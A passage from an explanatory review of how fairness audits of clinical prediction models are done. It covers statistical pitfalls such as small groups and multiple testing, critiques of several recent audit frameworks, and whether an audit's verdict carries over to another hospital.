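| 20 | 50 | 24 points |

Now suppose the auditor divides the patients into ten groups, finds a 14-point gap between the best and the worst, and asks another hospital to measure the gap between the same two groups. On average, the second hospital will find no gap. The finding will seem not to have carried over, but only because the first gap was due to chance.

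*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) tested six ways of summarizing the differences among many groups, including the largest gap and the variance. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 groups, all six overestimated the true differences. An audit by language, with 40 groups, could therefore seem to show more unfairness than an audit by age, with 15, even if the true differences were the same.

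The observed variance between groups is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so subtracting the average sampling variance gives an estimate of the true variance. If the true positive rates measured in ten groups have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and sampling error alone would produce 4.6 points, the estimated true standard deviation is √(5.5² − 4.6²), or about 3 points. This shows roughly how much the groups differ overall, but not which group the model serves worst.

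Confidence intervals don't automatically fix the problem. The bootstrap, a common method, draws new samples from the audit's own patients and recalculates the measure each time. The original sample already contains chance differences between groups, and each new draw adds more. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical performance, the usual 95 percent bootstrap interval for the variance between groups missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 repetitions. An interval that corrected for both sources of error included zero in more than 99 percent of them. They also applied both methods to a model that predicts income from census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero.

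Testing each group separately also makes false findings more likely. If a model is perfectly fair and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, lowers that chance to below 5 percent by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0025. But it also raises the minimum detectable difference from 18 to 25 points when each group has 100 patients with the outcome, so finding no significant gaps is even weaker evidence of fairness than it would be without the correction.

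Some findings are too strong for multiple testing to explain. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, 6 of 17 groups had a true positive rate significantly different from everyone else's, when chance alone would produce about one at the 5 percent level. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) treats an audit as many tests at once. Applied to COMPAS, the reoffending score discussed earlier, its method flags nearly every group of defendants under 25 as having a false positive rate at least 5 percent above average. The gap among Black defendants was concentrated among younger ones, so age seems to explain part of the well-known racial gap.

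Bissoto and colleagues also had an algorithm divide the X-rays into 15 groups, whose true positive rates ranged from 10 to 98 percent. The rates differ partly because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups. In the group with the highest rate, the model flagged nearly everyone, so it caught 98 percent of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2 percent of the other X-rays. Such groups can help developers find failures, but the gaps between them aren't comparable with a gap by sex or race.

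### Finer groups and different measures

Two audits of the same predictions can disagree because they use different measures or group the patients differently. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested several fairness corrections for a mortality model on 4,400 intensive care stays in Boston, of which 494 ended in death. One correction, which gave some patients more weight in training, brought the false positive rate close to zero in every group. An auditor who looked only at false positives would have chosen it. But across ethnic groups, its median true positive rate was only about 15 to 45 percent, compared with 70 to 96 percent for the uncorrected model and the other methods.

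The researchers then divided the patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance together, which made 30 groups with a median of five deaths each. Their own version of the model caught 80.5 percent of deaths among Black patients overall. Among Black women, it caught 17 of 18 deaths (94 percent) in those on Medicare and 2 of 5 (40 percent) in those with "other" insurance. Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the 40 percent figure is imprecise, and its 95 percent interval runs from 12 to 77 percent. An exact test of this one pair gives a p-value of about 0.02, but 30 groups form 435 pairs, so at least one pair would probably look this different by chance.

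They argue that overall figures also hide differences among larger groups, citing four groups of white patients with 41 to 101 deaths each. True positive rates in these groups ranged from 68 to 78 percent. But if all four groups had the same underlying rate, sampling error alone would produce a range of about 11 points on average, so this 10-point range is not evidence of a difference.

The evidence on false alarms is better because many more patients survived. Among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", the false positive rate was 35 percent for those on Medicare and 23 percent for those with other insurance, women and men combined. White patients on Medicare also had more false alarms than white patients with other insurance, among both women and men. Since Medicare mainly covers older people, age may explain much of this. Dividing patients more finely did reveal this pattern,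 but it mostly reflects insurance or age, and finding it doesn't require looking at all 30 combinations.

### When a gap of zero means nothing

A gap can be zero because a model fails equally for everyone, as with the heart failure equation that flagged none of the patients who died. Yao (2026), in *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball*, reassessed a model that sorts young athletes into low, moderate and high risk of injury. In a test set of 200 athletes, 13 of the 104 female athletes and 9 of the 96 male athletes were at high risk. The model identified none of them, so its true positive rate was zero for both sexes and the gap was 0.0000. The combined equalized odds gap was 0.0005, so the model would pass any audit that reported only the gap.

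The model was still 75 percent accurate because it rated 198 of the 200 athletes as low risk. The two it rated high risk were actually at low risk. Yao says that the small gaps don't demonstrate fairness. They also don't establish that the model fails equally for both sexes. It identified none of the 13 female and 9 male high-risk athletes, but with so few cases, the 95 percent intervals for the true positive rate extend up to 23 percent for female athletes and 30 percent for male athletes.

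An earlier version of the same model also had a gap of zero, for the opposite reason. It used strength and endurance as inputs and identified every high-risk athlete. But a simple rule based on those two variables reproduces the dataset's risk labels exactly, so the model had only learned that rule, which it could apply equally well to every group without predicting any real injuries. The data come from a public website that doesn't document who collected them or whether the athletes are real, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence about sport.

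A reader can recognize both kinds of empty result if the audit reports the gap along with each group's true positive rate and number of patients with the outcome.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models with the same accuracy can have different gaps between groups, so a hospital that replaces an audited model with an equally accurate one can't assume the audit still applies. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the outcome. Model A catches 80 of the men and 60 of the women, and model B catches 60 of the men and 80 of the women. Both catch 140 of the 200, but the gap between men and women is reversed.

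Real models with the same overall performance can disagree about many patients. In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five kinds of model to predict death among about 4,400 covid-19 patients at five Brazilian hospitals. All five had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86, yet one model's predicted risks explained only 56 to 80 percent of the variation in another's. All five models were correct for 66.5 percent of the test patients and wrong for 11.5 percent. For the remaining 22 percent, some models were correct and others were wrong.

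The researchers also grouped the patients by clinical characteristics, such as anemia, and found that no model was best in every group. They didn't measure gaps by race, which was recorded for only 15.5 percent of patients. So the study shows that equally accurate models could easily have different fairness gaps, but not how often they do.

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, looked for patient groups in which two mortality models, a random forest and a logistic regression, differ most. Both models were trained on intensive care patients in Boston and tested on patients from Boston and the eICU hospitals. Of 158 groups, nine had a difference in AUROC clearly above 0.05, eight of them among patients with a heart diagnosis. But the models' overall AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.75, a wider gap than the 0.02 the study allowed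 for "comparably good" models, so part of the disagreement may be because one model is better.

When Adu Bonsu compared five models instead of two, 67 of the 158 groups had at least one pair of models that differed by more than 5 points. Five models form ten pairs, and the largest of ten differences tends to be large even when chance is the only cause. Most groups were also too small for a reliable comparison:

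| Groups defined by | Share with enough patients |
|---|---|
| One characteristic, such as diagnosis | 75% |
| Two characteristics | 31% |
| Three characteristics | 0% |

A group's rank in one half of the evaluation data was almost unrelated to its rank in the other half, with a correlation of 0.03. The two rankings used somewhat different measures, which may partly explain the low correlation. Still, a hospital shouldn't treat such a ranking as a list of the groups most at risk. In simulations with groups of only 25 patients and no real difference, the method reported a difference 61 percent of the time.

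### The same model on different computers

The same model can make different decisions if the software computes its scores differently. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and many systems round more coarsely to save time or memory. Differences in rounding can move a patient's score across the decision threshold if it is very close to it.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the models, records and thresholds fixed and varied only these settings. One of the models, a small language model, made 204,204 yes-or-no predictions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. With standard 32-bit arithmetic, its decisions were identical on three processors. A faster setting that rounds numbers during the calculation changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and the two sets only partly overlapped. None of these arithmetic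 changes altered a fairness verdict in the tests planned in advance.

More compressed versions of the model had larger effects. An 8-bit version changed 822 of the 19,938 readmission decisions. Some of these changes occurred because it flagged a different number of patients. If each version had flagged its own top 10 percent, 232 patient stays, or about 12 percent of the list, would have been replaced by others. This model ranked patients barely better than chance, so the figures might be different for a model that ranks them well.

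Compression also changed some verdicts. To pass, a model needed a gap of no more than 5 points, so a verdict was uncertain if the gap's 95 percent interval included 5. At the thresholds fixed in advance, compression changed 6 of the 17 uncertain verdicts and none of the other 43 across the language model and two simpler types of model. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a larger language model showed the same pattern under a rule they had fixed beforehand.

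The pattern did not hold everywhere. At a different threshold, the 8-bit version of the small language model passed an equalized odds check that the original, with an interval of 6.5 to 8.1 points, had clearly failed. In a separate test of whether a gap in flagging rates was acceptably small, converting one of the simpler models to 8-bit also reversed a result that had seemed settled.

In one audit of that larger model, which predicted whether people had jobs, the 8-bit version passed because it reduced the demographic parity gap between men and women from 5.7 to 4.2 points. But it also flagged 54 percent of people instead of 45 percent. When Zhang and Chu made both versions flag the same number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again. Most of the apparent gain in fairness therefore came from flagging more people, which lowering the threshold would also do.

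Retraining can affect an audit more than arithmetic can. When the researchers retrained a small neural network, changing only its random starting point, 6 of its 60 verdicts changed. If a vendor retrains a model on the same data, the result is a different model that the old audit doesn't cover, even if its reported accuracy is the same.

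## What have the makers of reusable audit frameworks shown?

An audit framework is a set of steps, usually published with code, for auditing any model of a certain kind. The people who build one often call it reusable, which can mean four things:

- The software runs elsewhere, so another team can install it and get a result.
- The steps apply elsewhere, so the same checks make sense for another model or hospital and find the problems that exist there.
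- The settings work elsewhere, so a rule such as "raise an alarm at 30 points" makes about as many mistakes in a new population as in the old one.
- The verdict holds elsewhere, so a model that passed at one hospital would pass at another.

Two recent proposals make broad claims. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) combines a readmission model with a fairness audit and a monitoring plan. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (Alberola, Copado and colleagues, 2026) presents FADOP, a pipeline that takes a clinical dataset and produces a recommendation, such as "revise the data" or "validate externally". The table shows the wording of these claims, and of those in four other proposals, next to the data behind them.

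| Proposal | Its own wording | Tested on | Gaps of one model compared in two real populations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röösli and colleagues | "broadly applicable" | Intensive care patients in Boston and at Stanford | Yes |
| Adisa | "potentially applicable to U.S. hospitals" | One Boston hospital | No |
| Alberola and colleagues | "reusable, clinically interpretable, and reproducible" | An HIV trial and a public stroke dataset | No, each dataset had its own models |
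| Roy and colleagues (KAISEN) | Results "do not establish clinical validity" | Simulated patients | No |
| Adu Bonsu | "reproducible approach for ranking subgroup vulnerability" | Boston and 208 other US hospitals | No, it measures disagreement between models |
| Zhang and Chu | "domain-specific reporting specification" | Four public datasets on several computers | No, the patients stayed the same |

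### Code that runs without an error

Showing that software runs at a second hospital is easy but proves little. For example, in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, researchers trained a mortality model in Boston and applied it to 138,868 stays in eICU, the multi-hospital US database. They could reconstruct only 18.4 percent of the model's inputs there, so the code filled in the rest. An earlier version of the code had filled gaps with zeros during training but with the training average at the new hospitals.

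With this mismatch, the model had an AUROC of 0.59 in eICU and overestimated mortality by an average of 33 percentage points. When the researchers used one rule throughout, the AUROC was 0.73 and the overestimate was 2 points. The faulty version produced no error message, and its results in Boston looked normal. An auditor who used it to compare groups would have measured the effects of a programming mistake and could easily have attributed them to the new patients.

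Zhang and Chu address a narrower kind of software portability, from one computer setup to another. In their protocol, the auditor lists the permitted setups in advance, runs the model at least twice on each, and reports the range of every fairness gap. The hospital may then claim that the verdict applies across those setups, but not to any others. If the processor or its driver changes, the audit must be reopened.

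One of their results shows why the range matters. In an analysis that weighted people to represent the wider population, lower-precision arithmetic moved one gap from 4.999 points to 5.01 on one processor and 5.03 on another. The limit was 5 points, so the verdict changed from pass to fail. A difference of about 0.03 points is trivial, but a report that gave only "pass" or "fail" would make it look important.

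The protocol is also demanding. It requires a record of the software library that performs the low-level calculations. Zhang and Chu admit that they did not record its version for any of their own runs, so every record in their study is incomplete by their definition. A hospital that rents a model through a vendor's server would have even more difficulty getting this information.

### KAISEN's five phases

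KAISEN is unusual because Roy and colleagues tried to break their own framework. It has five phases:

1. Divide patients into groups and mark those too small to test.
2. Measure gaps in error rates, AUROC and calibration.
3. Diagnose whether a gap comes from the model or from wrong outcome labels.
4. Adjust the probabilities and decision thresholds of each group.
5. Monitor the gap over time and raise an alarm if it grows.

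The researchers simulated the patients so that they would know the right answer for each phase. They generated three sets of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. Each patient had a hidden level of social advantage, which depended partly on race and influenced income, education, neighborhood and insurance. The models' inputs excluded these characteristics but included clinical variables correlated with them.

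The 16 simulated diseases have too much in common to count as 16 separate tests. The equation that generates outcomes uses a shared set of clinical coefficients, and the main difference described is the base rate, which ranges from 17 to 38 percent. So it isn't surprising that income, insurance, education and neighborhood had the four largest gaps in all 16. Roy and colleagues say this ranking is a property of their simulation, not an estimate of what happens in clinics.

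The second phase shows why audits should report the minimum detectable difference with each gap. The average equalized odds gap by race was 27 points and was significant in 11 of 16 diseases. The gap by food security was only 19 points but was significant in all 16. The smallest race group had about nine patients with the outcome, compared with 123 in the smaller food security group. The age gap of 11 points was never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues rightly conclude that this result does not show whether the model is fair by age.

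They are less careful about combinations of characteristics. When patients were grouped by both income and race, the average gap was 64 points, and the paper's discussion describes such gaps as consistently "amplified". But the smallest of these 12 groups averaged less than one patient with the outcome. In a group with one such patient, the true positive rate can only be 0 or 100 percent, so a huge gap is almost guaranteed. The paper does call these results descriptive and reports no significance tests for them.

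The calibration results have a similar weakness. The average calibration error was about 7 points, but the error in the worst part of the risk range averaged 34 points, which Roy and colleagues interpret as severe local miscalibration. They divided each group into ten risk bands and counted a band even if it held only one patient. If that patient had a predicted risk of 40 percent and got the disease, the band's error would be 60 points. Half the groups had about 300 patients or fewer, so much of the 34-point error could be due to chance.

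The framework's planning table is also inconsistent. One column implies that an audit needs about 850 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap, while another implies that it needs more than 8,000. One column may count all patients and the other only those with the outcome, but the paper doesn't specify this, so a hospital shouldn't use the table to plan an audit.

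### A diagnosis that fails silently

In the third phase, auditors look for the cause of a gap. The model may rely on a proxy, a variable that partly stands for group membership. For example, the number of past clinic visits may reflect a patient's insurance as much as their health. Alternatively, the recorded outcomes may be wrong more often in one group.

KAISEN runs two tests. The proxy test replaces the disadvantaged patients' values in the suspected proxy columns with values typical of the reference group, then measures how much the predictions change. The label test checks whether predictions and recorded outcomes disagree more for the disadvantaged patients than for other patients. KAISEN compares both results with a control, the same simulated population without the injected problem. If neither result is clearly above the control, the diagnosis is "no material disparity". Otherwise,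 KAISEN attributes the disparity to the model if the proxy result rose at least as much as the label result, and to the labels if it didn't.

Roy and colleagues first tested this on 144 cases, and the diagnosis was right in all of them. They injected no problem into a third of the cases, inflated the proxy columns of the disadvantaged group in another third, and changed about 40 percent of the outcome labels of uninsured patients in the rest.

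They then ran the proxy test on the wrong columns. All 48 simulated populations had a problem with the model, but KAISEN did not identify it in any of them. It reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the problem to the labels in 12. The first result would lead a hospital to stop looking, and the second would lead it to spend money rechecking records. The output would not reveal the mistake, because the test gives the same low number on irrelevant columns as it does on relevant columns in a fair model.

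When both problems were present, KAISEN identified the model as the source in 21 populations and the labels in 27. The rule allows only one answer, so every answer was incomplete. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing and justifying the proxy columns before the audit, and treating the result as a guide to further investigation.

A more basic obstacle to using the diagnosis in a hospital is that it needs a control. The researchers could generate a twin of each population without the problem, which a hospital can't do. The diagnosis scored 144 out of 144 with those twins, but a hospital would have to find a substitute for them, and nobody knows how accurate the diagnosis would then be.

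The paper also reports results from a "validation cohort" of simulated diabetes and sepsis patients. With the wrong columns, the diagnosis again showed no disparity in five of six runs, and group-specific thresholds again reduced the equalized odds gap in all six. As the researchers acknowledge, the same generator produced both sets of patients, whereas a validation cohort in most clinical papers consists of patients from somewhere else. The agreement shows that the results don't depend on one batch of random numbers, but not that they would carry over to a population that works differently.

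### The drift alarm

KAISEN's fifth phase uses a method called CUSUM, a running sum of deviations. The monitor first estimates the normal equalized odds gap from eight batches of 1,200 patients. For each later batch, it updates its total:

**new total = old total + (this batch's gap − normal gap) − 0.5 points**

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The half point stops small fluctuations from building up. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit.

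Suppose the normal gap is 20 points and the limit is 31, which was about the average at the middle setting. If the gap rises to 30 points and stays there, each batch adds 9.5 points and the alarm sounds at the fourth batch. But if chance made the gap look smaller in the first eight batches, so that the monitor uses 15 points as the normal gap, each ordinary batch with a gap of 20 points adds 4.5 points. The alarm then sounds at the seventh batch although nothing has changed.

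As mentioned earlier, almost all of the monitor's errors came from two of the three random versions of the population. At the middle setting, the results for the 16 diseases in each version were:

| Version of the population | Real changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Second | 9 of 16 | 0 |
| Third | 16 of 16 | 27 |

The second version had the noisiest early data. The monitor sets its limit at six times the standard deviation of those data, so the limit was high where a change was hardest to detect. In the third version, the estimate of the normal gap was lower and less stable, which probably caused the false alarms, as in the example above. All 27 came from five diseases, for which the monitor checked 60 batches before any real change, a rate of nearly one false alarm for every two batches. The overall average of one per 21 batches is not representative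 of any of the three versions.

Changing the limit didn't solve the problem. The loosest setting caught 41 of 48 changes with 59 false alarms, and the strictest caught 38 with 11 false alarms. Seven changes, all in the second version, went undetected at every setting.

Roy and colleagues conclude that an alarm limit tuned on one cohort "fails to transfer" to another, but they didn't test this because they never applied one cohort's limit to another. The error rates differed widely even with local limits, which is more discouraging than their conclusion because it means local tuning may not be enough. With only three versions, we can't tell how often a hospital would get a poor limit by chance. A longer tuning period would help, but eight batches already take 9,600 patients, or four years for a unit that admits 200 a month.

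### Pass marks

Most frameworks set limits that a model must meet to pass, and the choice of limit can matter more than the choice of framework. Adisa accepts a gap of up to 10 points in the false negative rate. Zhang and Chu use 5 points for the equalized odds gap, though they call this a diagnostic criterion, not a fairness standard. A model with a 7-point gap in the false negative rate would pass Adisa's audit but fail Zhang and Chu's.

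The same limit can also allow more missed cases at one hospital than at another. FADOP rejects a correction if it lowers balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, by more than 5 points. Alberola and colleagues point out that if a 5-point loss comes entirely from the true positive rate, that rate drops by 10 points. With a base rate of 5 percent, this adds one missed case per 200 patients; with a base rate of 20 percent, it would add four. They describe the 5 points as a default that users can change, and a hospital where the outcome is common would have good reason to do so.

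*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* flags a group for attention if its average predicted risk is more than 2 points from its actual death rate. In Boston, this flagged Black patients, whose risk the model overestimated by 2.4 points, and patients of other or unknown race, whose risk it underestimated by 3.0 points. Without retraining, the same model overestimated the average patient's risk by 2.6 points in eICU and by 3.0 points at Stanford. The 2-point limit would therefore have flagged both of these cohorts as a whole, without showing which groups the model served worse.

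Some settings look more objective than they are. Adu Bonsu ranks patient groups by an index that combines how much two models disagree about a group with severity, measured by how many of its patients die. Disagreement and severity each get a weight of 0.25, and their product gets 0.5. These weights depend on a minimum set in the paper's mathematical derivation, although the paper says they are not an independent design choice. The derivation requires the first two weights to be at least 0.25 and then finds that the smallest permitted value is best, so a minimum of 0.3 would have made them both 0.3.

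### Procedures tried on more than one dataset

Röösli and colleagues have the strongest evidence that an audit's steps can be repeated at another hospital, because they repeated theirs at a second one. At each of their three stages (in Boston, at Stanford, and at Stanford after retraining), the auditor describes the patients and missing data, compares performance and calibration between groups, and reports everything in a standard format.

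The description of missing data showed that the model received different information at the two hospitals, which an auditor who skipped this step would not have noticed. In Boston, 81 percent of stays had no record of the patient's height, compared with 10 percent at Stanford. Measures of consciousness such as eye opening were missing more often at Stanford (14 percent) than in Boston (about 1 percent).

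The evidence for calling the procedure "broadly applicable" is limited, because one team audited one model for one outcome at two academic hospitals. Nobody knew the true gaps in advance, so the study can't show how often the procedure would miss one. Reusing a procedure can also mean reusing a poor setting. The team kept the developers' 50 percent threshold at Stanford, where the model flagged only 18.6 percent of deaths. But the procedure doesn't depend on its verdicts staying the same, and several did change.

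Alberola and colleagues also used two datasets, but to test whether one pipeline could handle two different prediction problems and produce comparable reports. One dataset came from a clinical trial of HIV treatments, in which they predicted death within a year. The other was a stroke-risk dataset from Kaggle, a website where users share data. This tests the software and steps, but it can't show whether a fairness verdict holds elsewhere, because the outcomes, inputs and models all differ between the two datasets.

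Adu Bonsu recommends repeating the audit at every hospital, because the index ranged from 0.03 to 0.39 across 145 of them. The advice is sensible, but this range is weak evidence for it. At a hospital with the minimum of 50 test patients, a 10 percent death rate would mean the result depended on five deaths. The index also includes the death rate, so it would differ between hospitals even if the two models disagreed equally at all of them.

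### Verdicts from one hospital

Adisa audited a readmission model on 62,285 admissions to the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC. The model passed for all 16 groups, which were defined by race, age, sex and insurance. The largest gaps were 3.4 points in false negative rate and 3 points in AUROC.

This is good evidence about that hospital. Even the smallest race group probably had about 350 readmissions, so the largest gap between race groups has a margin of error of roughly 6 points and is unlikely to exceed the 10-point limit. However, the model served none of the groups well, missing between 37 and 41 percent of readmissions in each.

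The paper claims more than its evidence supports in several places. It refers to "fairness guarantees", although one audit of past patients can't guarantee fairness for future ones. It attributes the AUROC gap between insurance groups to differences in patients' complexity and not to bias, but reports no analysis that tests this.

More seriously, its conclusion merges results from two models. The AUROC of 0.696 comes from XGBoost, while the good calibration and the fairness results come from LightGBM, which had an AUROC of 0.689. The paper reports no fairness audit of XGBoost, so a hospital that chose XGBoost for its accuracy would have no audit for it. It couldn't rely on the LightGBM audit instead, because models with similar AUROCs can still have different fairness gaps.

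Adisa names the single hospital as a limitation and leaves testing at several sites to future work. The monitoring system is also only a plan so far, because Adisa specifies limits for drift, speed and errors but hasn't tested them in live use. So "potentially applicable to U.S. hospitals" expresses a hope about all four kinds of reuse, based on evidence from one hospital.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* comes closer to testing whether an audit's verdict holds in a new cohort, but doesn't test it. The researchers tested their mortality model on patients from the eICU hospitals, Stanford, and a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in Boston to between 0.72 and 0.83 in these three cohorts. But they audited the model by race, sex, age and type of unit only on the Boston test patients. Other researchers have audited models by race in eICU, so the data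 for at least one comparison existed.

The paper includes an external validation and a fairness audit, but it did not validate fairness externally. Its other results give reasons to doubt that fairness would have held up. A calibration adjustment fitted in Boston improved calibration in Bern but worsened it in eICU. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the basic version of the model underestimated mortality by 3 points in Boston and overestimated it by 17 points at Stanford.

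### What toolkits leave to the user

Many audits rely on general software for measuring fairness. The best-known packages are Aequitas (from the University of Chicago), AI Fairness 360 (from IBM) and Fairlearn (which began at Microsoft). A user supplies the predictions, the outcomes and each patient's group, and the software calculates the gaps between groups. The packages also include methods for reducing these gaps.

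Alberola and colleagues list what the user still has to decide: whether the recorded outcome matches the clinical question, whether the inputs would be available at the time of prediction, whether the threshold makes clinical sense, and whether each group is large enough. In their comparison, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn partly help with thresholds and small groups, but not with the outcome or the inputs. FADOP has a check mark in every row except the one that names each tool's main field. That result was easier to achieve because Alberola and colleagues designed the table themselves, but their list of gaps is fair.

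Some problems, such as errors in input timing, would not show up in any fairness calculation. In the Boston database, 1,211 intensive care stays have a discharge summary dated within the first six hours. Staff filed almost all of these summaries later, often after the outcome was clear. Patients in these stays died at nearly three times the overall rate. A model that used the summaries would partly be reading the outcome it was supposed to predict. It might do so equally well for every group, and any of the toolkits would then report small gaps.

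Selection causes the same difficulty. In the earlier example of patients scanned for pneumonia, a toolkit would report the misleading true positive rates without any warning, because it has only the records of scanned patients.

*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* proposes to fill part of this gap with provenance, a continuous record of where data came from and what happened to them. It describes fairness toolkits as a source of corrections and its own framework as the "diagnostic layer" that helps users choose among those corrections. A record of who got a scan would have exposed the problem with the pneumonia data. But KAISEN's third phase, also a diagnostic layer, pointed to the wrong remedy in a quarter of the populations when it had the wrong columns, so a diagnostic framework needs its own test on cases where the cause is known.

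### The portability trap

Selbst, Boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that the wish for reusable tools is a source of error. Programmers learn to value code that works in many settings, and they write it by leaving out whatever is specific to one setting. Those details can be the ones that matter most for fairness. The paper defines the "portability trap" as the failure to see that a solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another.

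Clinical models support this argument. KAISEN's analysis of hospital decisions prioritizes calibration for mortality scores but missed cases for readmission scores, because a patient missed by a readmission model goes home without extra help. An audit tool with one built-in definition of fairness would be wrong for at least one of these uses. The same model can also need different audits at hospitals that respond differently to its flags.

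The best argument for standard tools is that nobody can compare hospitals without them. If one hospital reports a gap in AUROC between two age bands and another reports a gap in missed cases among four age bands, their results can differ for reasons unrelated to their patients. Röösli and colleagues had to use the same measures and exclusion rules in both places to see that the gap between insurance groups had disappeared at Stanford.

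Standard definitions also let hospitals combine their counts. Suppose 20 hospitals each have 33 patients with the outcome in each of two groups. Alone, each hospital could reliably detect a gap in true positive rate only if it were about 32 points or more. Together they have 660 such patients per group and could detect an average gap of about 7 points. Pooling may be the only way to learn anything useful about small groups of patients. But opposite gaps at different hospitals could cancel out in the average, so a hospital could not infer its own gap from it.

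The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The portability trap is a strong argument against standardizing what counts as fair, because that depends on what staff do with a prediction, but a much weaker one against standardizing how hospitals count a model's results. If hospitals reported, for each group and at a few shared thresholds, how many patients with and without the outcome the model flagged, others could calculate whichever error rates mattered for their own use. They would still need to know who entered the data and how staff recorded the outcome, and no toolkit can determine that from the counts.

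## What evidence is needed before an audit is reused?

A hospital that reads a favorable audit from elsewhere wants to know whether the gap among its own patients would be acceptable. It can look for evidence in six ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What the hospital needs | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching cohort descriptions | The audit report | Differences that nobody recorded |
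| Tests for distribution shift | Data on local patients | Whether a difference affects the gap |
| A gap estimated without local outcomes | Local patients' inputs | A change in the risk that goes with given inputs |
| A local sample with outcomes | Past records | Faults in the live data |
| A silent trial | The model running on live data, with its predictions hidden from staff | How staff will respond to the predictions |
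| Monitoring in use | The model in routine use | Outcomes that the model's own flags prevented |

### Matching descriptions and shift tests

Comparing the tables of patient characteristics for the source and local cohorts takes very little effort, and it can reveal a clear warning sign, such as base rates that were equal for men and women in the source cohort but differ locally.

A good match between two sites is weak evidence for reusing an audit, because patients can differ even when the sites share a specialty and a country. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries. Mean patient age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centers, and ages and tumor sizes differed even among cancer centers in Italy.

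Descriptions of patients also leave out how a hospital works. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, recent falls and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. Matching them on details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order as well lowered it to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The model had apparently relied on how the hospital took its X-rays, which a table of patient characteristics would not include.

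Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) add in *All models are local* that there is no validated measure of how similar two populations are. A hospital that judges its patients "similar enough" therefore can't check that judgment against any standard.

Tests for distribution shift have the opposite weakness in large datasets, because they nearly always detect a shift. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant shifts between X-ray collections in every distribution they examined. Yet some of their fairness results carried over, so a hospital can learn little about its own fairness gap from a significant shift alone.

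### Estimating a gap without local outcomes

A hospital usually has its patients' inputs long before it knows their outcomes. It can use them to estimate a fairness gap by reweighting, which means counting each source patient more or less heavily until the source cohort has the same mix of inputs as the target cohort. Within each group of patients,

**weight = share of target patients with these inputs ÷ share of source patients with these inputs**

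The estimated true positive rate is the total weight of the source patients who had the outcome and whom the model flagged, divided by the total weight of all source patients who had the outcome.

In the earlier mortality example, hospital B has more low-risk women than hospital A. The score can stand in for all the inputs because a given score corresponds to the same risk at both hospitals.

| Women's score | Women at A (deaths) | Women at B | Weight | Weighted deaths |
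|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, not flagged | 600 (60) | 800 | 1.33 | 80 |
| 0.3, flagged | 300 (90) | 150 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 0.6, flagged | 100 (60) | 50 | 0.5 | 30 |

The estimated true positive rate for women is 75/155, or 48 percent, which matches the true figure at hospital B. The men's mix is the same at both hospitals, so their weights are all 1 and their rate stays at 71 percent. Hospital B could therefore find its 23-point gap without knowing which of its patients died.

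Reweighting works only under two assumptions. The first is that patients with the same inputs and group have the same risk of the outcome at both hospitals. The second is overlap, meaning every kind of patient in the target cohort also appears in the source cohort. If hospital B treats women over 90 and hospital A never did, no weight can make up for the missing patients.

A small overlap between the cohorts is nearly as bad as none. Suppose half of the women at the new hospital have kidney failure, but only 10 of the 1,000 women in the source audit did. Each of those 10 women gets a weight of 50. The usual formula for effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives about 40, which means the 1,000 women provide about as much information as 40 unweighted ones. An auditor should report the effective sample size with the estimate.

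The assumption about risk does not hold in the pneumonia example. At hospital A, the model flagged 240 of every 1,000 women, of whom 160 had pneumonia, and missed 40 cases among the other 760. At hospital B, it flags 135 of every 1,000 women. Reweighting multiplies hospital A's counts by 0.56 for flagged women and 1.14 for unflagged women, which gives 90 flagged cases, about 46 missed cases and an estimated true positive rate of 66 percent.

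The true figure is 80 percent, the same as for men, so the 14-point gap that reweighting produced isn't real. A hospital that skipped the calculation and trusted hospital A's equalized odds result would have been right. The estimate fails because reweighting assumes that the share of flagged women who have pneumonia is the same at both hospitals, when it is 67 percent at hospital A and 30 percent at hospital B.

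Hospital B could have assumed instead that pneumonia produces the same signs everywhere and only its base rate changes. The true positive rate then carries over unchanged, and the share of women flagged reveals the new base rate p:

**0.135 = 0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p), so p = 5 percent**

This is correct, but the same method would fail in the mortality example, where it gives the women at hospital B a death rate of minus 29 percent. Since a death rate can't be negative, the hospital would at least know that the assumption was wrong.

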